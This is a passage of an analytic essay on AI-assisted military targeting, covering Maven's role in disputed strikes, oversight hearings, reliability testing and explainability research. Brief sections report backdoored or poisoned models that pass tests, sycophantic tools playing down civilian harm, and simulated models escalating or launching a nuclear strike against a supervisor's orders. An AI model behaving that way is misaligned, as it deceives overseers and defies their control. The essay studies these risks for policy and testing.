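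The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, because they expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, staff were relying on a check for outdated records that Maven had not been set up to perform. A source told Bloomberg that after the attack became known, Palantir built tools to recheck the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies.

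The published evidence suggests that some staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the record was sound, which is an error of omission and a form of automation bias. It does not show that software picked out the school or decided to attack it, a point The New Indian Express also makes. The staff's superiors were responsible for the order to work fast and the loss of personnel, which would have weakened the review even if the staff had distrusted Maven completely.

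A real check could probably have saved the school. The playground was visible from space, and an analyst had noticed that the site had changed. Connecting two databases or looking at a recent picture would have been enough to find the mistake, without better software.

Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was outdated. Press TV is Iranian state media and has a motive to make American commanders look reckless, so its version needs caution. If the report is right, some commanders received the kind of warning that other staff were expecting from Maven and went ahead anyway, which is hard to describe as trusting a machine too much.

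Defense One concluded from the Minab strike that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate the steps. That is plausible, but one strike can't establish it, because the slow process had also left the error in the record on Minab for about a decade. Speed may have removed the last chance to correct it. Out-of-date records have also misled planners without AI. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people after the CIA misidentified the building. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still had the embassy at its old address.

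The Pentagon could resolve much of this by publishing its report. Officials told The Straits Times in October that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, and that advisers to the defence secretary planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing. Until the report comes out, the account of AI's role depends on what unnamed officials told reporters.

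### Earlier strikes: Syria and Somalia

Maven's record before it suggested attack options is also in dispute. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars published with The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. While most of the American sensors were watching al-Baghdadi's compound, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two farm labourers on their way home and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part became public only in 2026, with Katrina Manson's book.

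Maven correctly detected a vehicle, so more accurate detection wouldn't have helped. A person then decided that the vehicle was a threat while most of the sensors that might have shown who was inside were pointed elsewhere. He had the authority to hold fire, but apparently little independent information on which to base that decision.

Shabibi focuses mainly on Somalia, where American special forces received Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. He examines civilian harm around the time Maven arrived. According to the headline, the introduction of AI "saw increased civilian harm", but the claim in the subheading is more modest, that the analysis finds no evidence that AI reduced harm. Which American strikes used Maven remains classified, so outsiders can compare harm before and after it arrived but cannot compare strikes with and without it.

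A rise in harm after December 2017 could have several causes, and the most obvious is a change in the rules of engagement. On 1 April 2018 an American drone strike killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, who had accepted a lift in a pickup truck. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) reports that the task force acted under looser rules approved by the Trump White House. Its members watched live video of people getting into the truck and mistook the woman and child for an adult man. Pentagon investigators found confusion and inexperience among them but concluded that they had followed standard procedures. The strike came about four months after Maven reached Somalia, so it would count towards any rise in harm, but the known mistakes were made by people.

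The number of strikes has also depended heavily on who was president. Guardian figures cited in Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* show 219 American strikes in Somalia during Trump's first term, 51 under Biden, and 190 since Trump returned to office. If one strike in five killed a civilian, a rise from 20 strikes a year to 50 would take the number of such strikes from 4 to 10 even if the software had no effect. Harm per strike would be a fairer measure, but looser rules could raise that too. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that an investigation backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism linked the civilian toll of American strikes in four countries to the rules for authorising them and the amount of civilian harm commanders may accept.

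Even the number of civilian deaths is uncertain. Al Jazeera reports that the US military's Africa Command acknowledges six in Somalia over all its years of operations, while Airwars estimates that up to 170 civilians may have died in 103 incidents. Six deaths would be too few to show much of a trend.

A control group would help, such as another war with the same change of president but without Maven. Iraq and Syria can't serve as one, because Maven arrived there in the same month. The Pentagon could do much better by comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, from the same months and under the same rules. It would still have to account for the possibility that staff used Maven for the harder cases.

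Shabibi's analysis therefore can't show that Maven caused the increase. It is still relevant to the claim that AI makes strikes more precise, because a large benefit might have appeared in the figures despite the other changes, though those changes could easily have hidden a small one.

### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI shapes, particularly if the person approving lacks the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty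 International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute and a university ethics centre, and none of them spoke for the Pentagon.

Cooper gave the military's answer to this criticism in March, writing that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes the rest of his statement, which adds that AI can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. The statement doesn't show whether the time saved was used to check targets or to strike more of them.

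Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* makes a fuller case for the military. Under the Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, commanders have final authority over targets and acceptable risk, analysts verify the intelligence, and lawyers review the strike. These steps offer more protection than a single signature. They should catch a mistake in one person's reasoning, and perhaps a classifier's error if the analyst looks at the image again. They are much less likely to catch an error in a record that everyone relies on, and the false entry for Minab may have been such an error.

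The commanders' defenders describe who has the authority to decide, and nothing published about Minab or the wider war contradicts them on that. But the witnesses were mostly asking whether that person could have found a mistake. To answer them, the Pentagon would have to publish how many targets each approver handled, how long the reviews took and how often anyone refused.

War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* goes further than either group and argues that Western armed forces can't keep their current standard of human oversight while targeting at machine speed. It proposes that allied governments agree now on which judgements must remain human, and use the same technology to improve oversight. Palantir's new tools for reviewing intelligence are one example of using the technology this way. They might have caught the error at Minab if they had compared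 the record with fresh images or the analyst's note from 2019. They could also give staff another reason to assume that the software has already checked the intelligence.

A House proposal from June 2026 would require the Pentagon to establish or revise guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover software that the existing directive on autonomous weapons leaves out. Requiring only that a person approve each target would change little, because Pentagon policy already required people to select every target when the missiles hit Minab.

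## Reliability under combat conditions

A reviewer with time and a second source can catch some of a system's mistakes, but the number of mistakes depends on the system. A tool that did well in a summer exercise may do much worse in a muddy valley, with half its sensors jammed and an enemy who has studied it. A commander has good reason to trust it there only after someone has shown that it has a stated scope, current data and stable performance when conditions change. It must also resist deception, report its uncertainty accurately and behave safely when a link or sensor fails.

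CSET's report *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) groups its questions for commanders under scope, data and human-machine interaction. It covers operational decisions and excludes tools that select tactical targets, such as a guidance system for an assault rifle. But it counts generating targets for artillery as operational, so the software that searches for the launcher falls at least partly within its framework.

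### Scope and data

Tools with a narrower scope are easier to test. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that calculates which ground an observer, such as a sniper, can see from a given point, which an engineer can check by standing there. At the other extreme, companies have demonstrated a "battle buddy" built on a language model that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts courses of action and sends commands to a drone. Users who aren't told which of these tasks engineers have tested will probably use the tool for some untested ones.

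A useful scope statement for the brigade's classifier might be "finds wheeled rocket launchers in daylight video taken from below 2,000 metres, without snow". An officer who reads that in a snowy December can tell that her conditions are outside the scope, which she couldn't tell from a statement like "supports targeting".

CSET also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as where a shell will land, from predictions about people, such as where the launcher's crew will drive next. Even weather forecasts, which draw on good physics and enormous amounts of data, are reliable only about a week ahead. Engineers can add simulated data when real data are scarce, but a simulation of the crew's behavior mostly reflects its developers' assumptions.

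Headquarters may lack accurate data even about their own forces. Probasco and colleagues point out that units with poor communications may not report where they are, while another platform floods the system with readings from a single sensor. The map may then look best supported wherever one drone is circling. Each record also needs the date of the original observation, because a recently copied record may describe a building that is no longer a barracks.

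### When the battlefield stops matching the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. Suppose engineers trained the brigade's classifier on launchers filmed in summer on open grassland. By November, the crews hide their launchers under nets and the low sun casts long shadows. The drones fly twice as high to avoid new air defences, so each vehicle covers a quarter as many pixels. The same software now finds 60% of launchers instead of 90%, and wrongly flags 10% of other vehicles as launchers instead of 5%.

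Among 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them launchers, the model would flag 30 launchers and 95 other vehicles. About a quarter of its flags would be right, compared with almost half in summer. The scores on the screen might not fall, because the model computes them from the image and what it learned in summer.

Public tests give some idea of how large such drops in accuracy can be. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test for image classifiers, following the method behind the original ImageNet test as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, although they had not meant to make it harder.

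*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) includes a task closer to military work, in which a model uses satellite images to classify how a building or piece of land is used. A standard model trained on images from before 2013 was right 59.7 percent of the time on other images from those years and 53.0 percent on images from 2016 onwards. Its accuracy in whichever region it handled worst fell from 58.3 to 32.3 percent. An officer in that region who knew only the average drop of about seven points would have trusted the model far too much.

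Both tests are several years old, and newer models start from higher accuracy. Neither test involved an enemy, so the brigade can't use them to predict how much accuracy would drop in its valley. It could measure the drop itself by parking a captured launcher and some of its own trucks at known places, covering them with nets, flying a drone over them every week and counting the system's mistakes.

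### An enemy who looks for weak points

Unlike snow, an enemy searches for a model's weak points. Suppose a classifier misses 2% of launchers in a random test, all of them under one kind of cover. An enemy who discovers this can push the miss rate towards 100% by putting that cover on every launcher. The average from random testing is therefore a poor guide to how the system will perform against deception. Testers have to attack the system deliberately and report the worst result they could produce.

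Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe attacks at several stages. An adversary may corrupt the training data, teaching the model errors that engineers struggle to find later, or feed it false sensor data during an operation. Someone may also tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but differently under a particular condition. Research suggests that such hidden behaviour can survive safety measures, including deliberate attacks by testers. Because a clean test can't rule it out, a buyer also needs to know who built the model and who had access to it and its data. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence policy law, gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for its AI systems.

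A second sensor of a different kind makes deception harder. A dummy launcher that looks real on camera must also transmit like a real one to deceive a listening post. This protects a brigade only if the software keeps the two reports separate long enough for someone to notice that they conflict.

### When a link or a sensor fails

If a drone films a truck-mounted launcher in an orchard at 06:40 and then loses its link, a badly designed display will still show the launcher in the same place at 06:55. By then, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be ten kilometres away. A safer display would draw a growing circle around the last sighting and show how old the sighting is, and the weapon-matching tool would stop offering options that need an exact position.

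If the map of protected sites loses its connection to the database, a blank area should not look like an area without hospitals. The display could shade the whole area and label it "not checked". Staff will also need to plan without the software when a server or a network goes down. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who repeatedly defer to AI recommendations may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves. A headquarters that never practises without the software may not discover this loss until an outage.

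Software that expresses uncertainty honestly is harder to design, because some uncertainty would remain even if every sensor worked. Probasco and colleagues compare this uncertainty to tossing a fair coin. Thousands of tosses can establish that the probability of heads is 50%, but they don't help anyone predict the next toss. Probasco and colleagues recommend that software describe the record behind a prediction. For example, instead of "The launcher will stay for 25 minutes," it could display "Launchers stayed at least 25 minutes in 18 of 20 recorded cases." An officer could then see that 20 cases is a small number and ask whether they come from before the enemy changed its habits.

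A commander can't wait for certainty. Probasco and colleagues cite General Colin Powell's rule that a commander needs at least 40 percent of the information to decide, and that waiting for more than 70 percent often makes the decision too late. Nobody can measure information that exactly, but the rule is a fair warning against delaying over every uncertainty the system displays.

### Language models

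A language model needs its own tests because the same model may summarise reports well and plan badly. Language models also often invent facts. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, models made up an answer up to 94 percent of the time.

HalluLens dates from early 2025, and companies have since replaced the models it tested. A military tool would also normally search documents before answering, which should reduce fabricated answers. The wide range in its results is still a good reason to test each model on the task it will perform. A staff could invent a rocket battery, ask the software about it, and see whether it answers "no record" or supplies a commander's name and a location.

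Answers can also change with the wording of a question. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models for advice in a simulated crisis and compared the answers by meaning rather than exact wording. For most of the models, rephrasing a prompt without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the randomness in how a model picks words normally does. Some of the recommended courses of action had almost nothing in common.

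Variety in a system's answers can be useful when an officer wants ideas, since several plans may be sound, but it is a serious fault in an estimate of how many people are in a farmhouse. If the system gives different numbers for "How many civilians are at risk?" and "What is the civilian risk?" from the same data, neither number can be trusted.

A third fault is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that plays down expected civilian harm when an accurate figure would hinder the mission. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) measured the general tendency by disputing three chatbots' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The chatbots gave way in 58 percent of cases, and in about 15 percent of all cases they ended up with a wrong answer.

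Those questions were not military, and an officer might not argue with the software. But she can reveal the answer she wants by asking, "The families have left the farmhouse, haven't they?" Trainers could put the same case to a tool twice, once as an officer who wants the strike and once as one who opposes it. The harm estimate should not change. Having a separate program calculate the estimate, as with distances, would remove much of the problem.

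### Escalation in simulated crises

Some models have also recommended or taken aggressive action in simulated crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises two such experiments. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models play national leaders, and all five escalated at the start. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, and better reasoning didn't prevent it. In some simulations, a model launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

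In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Full nuclear attack was rare, but threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, though some reduced the level of violence.

These games are weak evidence about tactical advice, because a model playing a head of state chooses for itself between diplomacy, threats and war, while the brigade's tool advises a person about one launcher, under rules of engagement set by someone else. Payne adds that simulations like these are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. A high rate of escalation means little if officers in the same position would have escalated as often. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in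 the Fog of War* (2025) adapts Rivera's method to study legal risk, moral harm and regional bias, which are closer to a targeting officer's concerns, but its models still act for whole nations.

Payne's models never withdrew, and that result may well carry over to the tactical level, since the brigade's table of attack options doesn't offer waiting either. A staff could test for this by giving the tool 20 situations in which experienced officers would hold fire, then counting how often holding fire appears among its options. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest another way escalation could reach the tactical level. A tool may find the best way to destroy the launcher but leave out the political consequences of the missile landing near a border.

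### What a clean test can prove

If a system makes no serious mistake in 300 cases that represent how the brigade will use it, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. For other large tests without a failure, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

Testers can't show that a system's failure rate is zero. At a failure rate of 1%, the 13,000 strikes in the American campaign against Iran would have included 130 failures. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 cases without a failure. Any failure during the test increases the number of cases they need. To show that the rate is below 1%, they need about 470 cases if one fails and about 630 if two fail.

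The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the fighting. A test of 300 cases can be much weaker than it sounds:

| Test result | Failure rate it can't rule out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 300 independent cases, no failures | 1% |
| 300 independent cases, one failure | 1.6% |
| 15 of the 300 clean cases took place at night in rain, and the brigade fights at night in rain | 18% |
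| 300 clean video frames show only ten vehicles, and all frames of one vehicle succeed or fail together | 26% |

The guarantee no longer holds when the model, the data or the enemy changes. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They argue that a single test before deployment no longer works for models that do many tasks and change constantly. If a headquarters uses a language model for 20 kinds of task, testing it on 300 cases of each kind takes 6,000 cases, or 200 a day for 30 days. Testers can reuse the cases for the next model if they weren't in its training data, but someone still has to judge the new answers.

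Small failure rates also add up across a list. If each option has a 97% chance of being viable, as in the best result from DASH 3, and errors are independent, a set of 20 options has a 46% chance (1 − 0.97²⁰) of containing at least one unviable option. For a set of three, the chance is about 9%.

An officer's risk of choosing a bad option can be higher than the 3% she would face if she picked at random from the 20, because she will choose one that looks good, and some errors make an option look better than it is. For example, a strike whose harm estimate leaves out the families in the farmhouse will move towards the top of a list that puts the least harmful options first. If all 20 options depend on the same record, sets with bad options may be rarer, but an error in that record can leave her with no safe option.

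### What CSET asks of commanders

CSET asks commanders to set criteria for when their forces may use a system, and to train and formally qualify operators, with examinations for anyone involved in lethal operations. It also says units should be certified regularly and share performance data with analysts. Like the safety officers units already have, a responsible AI officer in each unit should pass on new information and record mistakes and harm.

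Repeated certification makes sense because test results go out of date. The examinations, like trials of training, need to include some wrong recommendations, or an officer could pass by agreeing with everything. Probasco and colleagues also want deployment to be reversible, so that a commander can stop using a system when conditions change, which requires staff who can still do the work without it. Probasco and colleagues suggest making at least some incident reports public so that another country's forces or a civilian user could avoid the same mistake.

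Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that these requests concern people, not the technology. A brigade commander can appoint an officer and run a weekly test with parked trucks, but depends on the Pentagon to assemble 3,000 realistic cases or find out whether somebody tampered with a model two years ago.

### Who tests the software

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 as the Pentagon's independent office for testing major weapons under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly.

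The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects of the cut. According to figures in its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the testing office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173. That works out at about three programmes per civilian post before the cut, almost six just after it and a little under four by January. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

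In August, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a critical letter to Hegseth from members of the House and Senate armed services committees. They put the original number of civilian posts at 126 and attribute the figure to GAO, though it may include posts missing from GAO's table. They write that the test office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July, and cite GAO's finding that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on one of the Pentagon's fast routes for buying equipment. New software bought through such a route could reach a headquarters without the office examining it.

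U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the Pentagon to set up a team under its chief digital and AI officer to write a standard method for assessing AI models. The method must include performance standards, test procedures and validation periods, and the level of assessment must match the risk of each use.

| Deadline | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
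| 1 January 2027 | Name the organisations that will lead on AI in each field |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |

The last deadline falls 22 months after the first strikes of the war with Iran. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to fund more testing of systems that affect the use of force without waiting for the framework.

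The law counts a system as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, among other conditions. Maven meets that threshold with more than 100,000 users, but a specialised tool that 40 targeting officers use every night would not, even if its mistakes were just as deadly. The team's guidelines could still cover the smaller tool, but the law doesn't require the Pentagon to assess it by 2028.

Other policies push towards faster adoption. Kane and Chaudhry report that the January strategy created a board with power to waive testing requirements set by the Pentagon's own rules rather than by law. They consider the removal of many old barriers overdue, but they object that a presidential memorandum in June called for reliable and controllable AI without naming an office to ensure it or directing money to the work. The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.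 A proposal from the House Armed Services Committee for the next defence bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

The office responsible for the Pentagon's "responsible AI" policy is understaffed. The department had 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit from October. At that time the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan were still unfinished in April. A council for sharing solutions between the services and agencies did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and give the council a charter.

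GAO notes that the January strategy also changed what the Pentagon means by responsible AI. The strategy calls for models free of company usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. That demand does not address how often the models are right.

GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some that identify targets or support tactical decisions. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this, but without monitoring, a headquarters could still be relying in November on results from a summer test.

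## Explanations and the chance to challenge a recommendation

An officer can learn from good tests how often a system is wrong in conditions like hers, but not whether it is wrong about a particular target, such as a launcher in an orchard. To judge that, she may want to know why the software recommends the strike, and many people in defence believe she shouldn't trust it otherwise. But there are several kinds of explanation, and some are little use to someone with two minutes to decide.

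### Four answers to "why?"

Suppose the top option in her table is to hit the launcher with the small missile on the drone overhead. The software could display any of these explanations:

| What it explains | What the officer might read (invented) | Use in two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works in general | "Ranks targets by detection score times target value. Trained on daylight video from summer." | Little, unless she read it earlier |
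| Which inputs drove this output | "Detection: mostly drone video, 06:40. Civilian estimate: building record, two years old." | Good for spotting an old or single source |
| Why this option and not another | "Arrives three minutes before the artillery shell and does not reveal the battery." | Good if she knows whether three minutes matter |
| What would change the recommendation | "Withdrawn if six or more people are in the farmhouse." | Best, because it gives her a fact to check |

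With the explanation in the bottom row, often called a counterfactual, she can ask the drone's operator to turn the camera towards the farmhouse and count people and cars. But the software can only calculate counterfactuals for things somebody has entered, so none will include the clinic down the road if nobody gave it a rule about the clinic.

A list of inputs is less helpful for images. Software can shade the parts of a picture that most affected a label, such as two long tubes on the back of a truck, but the shading would look the same if the tubes were irrigation pipes. A comparison of options is also limited, because the software can't explain why striking is better than watching if the table doesn't include watching.

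General explanations are meant to be read before a shift. When the software misses a launcher, there is no recommendation to explain, so of these explanations only the general ones can help. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that people tired from searching images may look only at what the software has highlighted, and recommend telling users what the software is likely to miss. They also found that experts often value general explanations more than explanations of single recommendations, because experts can judge the individual case from the raw data.

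### Whether trust requires an explanation

DARPA's explainable AI programme, as quoted in War on the Rocks, described such AI as essential if users are to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their artificial partners. The best argument for this is that an officer may have information the software lacks. Suppose two detections both score 0.81, and both scores are well calibrated. One is based on a clear view of launch tubes, the other mostly on a truck being parked where launchers parked last month. An officer who knows that displaced families now leave their trucks there can dismiss the second detection, but only if she can see what it is based on.

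This is a good reason to want explanations, but trust doesn't require them. Soldiers trust parachutes they couldn't explain, and an officer with no local knowledge would gain little from learning about the parking place.

In his 2024 article *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Wood questioned the importance that armed forces give to explainability. He argued that many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and that most military systems with AI use types simple enough to explain fairly easily. When a system is opaque, he argued, explanations mainly help the engineers who design and repair it, and are far less helpful to the people using it in the field. He considered it more important to get people and machines working well together. He also warned that users might think an explainable system less likely to make mistakes. He did not oppose developing explainable AI,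 but wanted to stop people expecting too much of it.

Wood was writing mostly about weapons. An explanation can't help someone who has already launched a homing missile decide whether to launch it, but it can help an officer choose from a table of options. Wood later made a similar point with Robbins and other colleagues in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), which argues that criticisms of one kind of military AI often don't apply to another. Their examples include a face-recognition system, which may be biased by people's looks, and a program that summarises intercepted Russian speech, which may misread a harmless local expression. An explanation that exposed one of these faults would not reveal the other. Wood and his colleagues add that software that recommends targets lets people hand over the decision about who might die, a problem they think autonomous weapons are less likely to raise.

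The claim that most military AI is simple is also dated, now that Maven uses language models. Wood's warning about false reassurance has held up much better, because experiments have tested something close to it.

### Subordinates who can't fully explain themselves

Commanders already depend on people whose reasoning they can't inspect. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, describes an experiment in which people memorised pairs of words. Those who had seen "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They gave reasons such as liking the box, and none mentioned the words. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographs, and the researcher sometimes secretly handed them the other one. They noticed the swap only a quarter of the time, and otherwise readily explained a choice they hadn't made.

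Stanislav Petrov gave clear reasons for doubting the missile warning of 1983, but he also spoke of a funny feeling in his gut. Kovite suspects that the feeling influenced him more than the reasons did. She suggests that explainable AI could one day make decisions that are easier to examine and correct than human ones.

Her examples show that it is unreasonable to demand a complete explanation from software when sergeants don't give one either. But a commander has other reasons to trust a sergeant. They may have trained together for years, and the sergeant may mention the cloud cover without being asked. Different sergeants also make different mistakes, whereas a fault in one program can affect every headquarters that uses it. A commander therefore needs explanations more from new software than from a familiar subordinate, at least until the software has a comparable record.

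### The good plan that no human would have thought of

Demanding an explanation may also mean rejecting the best ideas. In 1863 Ulysses Grant marched his army deep into enemy territory without a supply line to attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman thought the plan reckless but followed orders, and the city fell. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) expect AI to produce plans that look as wrong to commanders as Grant's did to Sherman. They cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as pivotal. They argue that the more original such a plan is, the harder it will be to understand. A commander would then have to follow a plan without understanding it or risk losing to an enemy who is willing to do so.

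These examples are famous because the plans worked. Suppose a system produces 100 plans, of which 97 are good, and an experienced staff thinks four look absurd. Three of those four are bad and one is brilliant. A commander who followed every absurd-looking plan would be right one time in four, despite the system's overall record. She would need to know the system's record on absurd-looking plans, and there will be few of those to learn from.

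AlphaGo could build such a record because Go has fixed rules and every game ends with a winner. *From Reliability to Fit* points out that in war, a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and a successful plan may have relied on a spurious correlation.

Hill and Blair propose a solution from artillery, where crews fire only when independent calculations of the aim match. Several separately developed AI systems would work on the same problem. If they agreed, their plan would go to the commander, and if they disagreed, people would investigate. This could catch many ordinary errors, provided the systems don't share the same bad data. It seems less suited to the problem Hill and Blair began with, a brilliant plan that the staff don't understand. Unless all the systems are good enough to find such a plan, they will disagree, and the staff will still have to judge it themselves.

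Staff officers who do not understand the overall logic of a plan can check parts of it, such as whether the trucks have enough fuel. They can sometimes begin with a step they can undo, like moving a drone. They can also ask who is inside a building the plan would strike, however clever the strike is.

### Better judgement or only more agreement

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, Romeo and Conti (2025) concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Both very technical and very simple explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI.

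In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants were right 49.8 percent of the time after seeing an AI's answers and 48.8 percent of the time after also seeing explanations, while their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* used eye tracking to see where experts looked. When explanations were on the screen, the experts paid more attention to them and less to the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. They accepted about as much of the advice as they did without explanations. An officer with two minutes to decide may similarly spend them reading a well-written justification and have no time left to watch the drone video.

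Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested a system similar to the brigade's fusion software. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs with written specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately. The researchers set the advice to be right 75 percent of the time, whether or not the two conclusions agreed.

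Participants who saw the two conclusions followed the advice more often when the conclusions agreed, although agreement meant nothing in this experiment. Seeing the conclusions conflict made no difference to what they did. For the orchard, this suggests that an officer who can open the satellite, radio and drone reports separately may be reassured when they match but not act any differently when they conflict. The participants' instinct would be reasonable with real sensors that fail for different reasons, because agreement between them usually does mean something.

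Some participants also received written explanations, which improved their accuracy by making them follow the advice more often but didn't help them reject bad advice. Following advice more often can raise accuracy when most of it is right. Suppose 75 of 100 recommended strikes are justified, and an officer approves 60 percent of them regardless of quality. She approves 45 justified strikes and rejects 10 unjustified ones, so she is right 55 times. If an explanation leads her to approve 80 percent, she is right 65 times. But she now approves 20 unjustified strikes instead of 15, and if a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a right one is good, the result is worse despite her higher accuracy.

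In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the AI's explanations tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may prefer evidence. Mishra and colleagues cite other research which found that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim independently than on whether they receive an explanation.

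### Experts and soldiers

Most of these experiments used members of the public, and experts at their own work may behave differently. Among the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks. In two more, experts did tasks unlike their normal work. Studies in which experts did realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias, and they include all four that found none. The pattern is fairly clear, but the count is rough because the groups that Ziadeh and Knoche describe add up to ten studies with bias instead of nine.

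This is encouraging for a headquarters staffed by experienced officers. However, Ziadeh and Knoche report that people depend more on AI when a task is complex or involves predicting the future. An expert may be unable to use her expertise if all she has is the software's estimate of who lives in a farmhouse.

Evidence from military users is scarcer. Shereshevsky reports that in the Israeli experiments on targeting, more detail closed the gap between human and machine advice. According to the abstract that Schneier reproduces, explainable features also led to "more thoughtful evaluations". A commenter on his post described these features as three points of source data for each proposed strike, which would mean that they explained the inputs. Neither finding shows that participants became better at telling justified strikes from unjustified ones.

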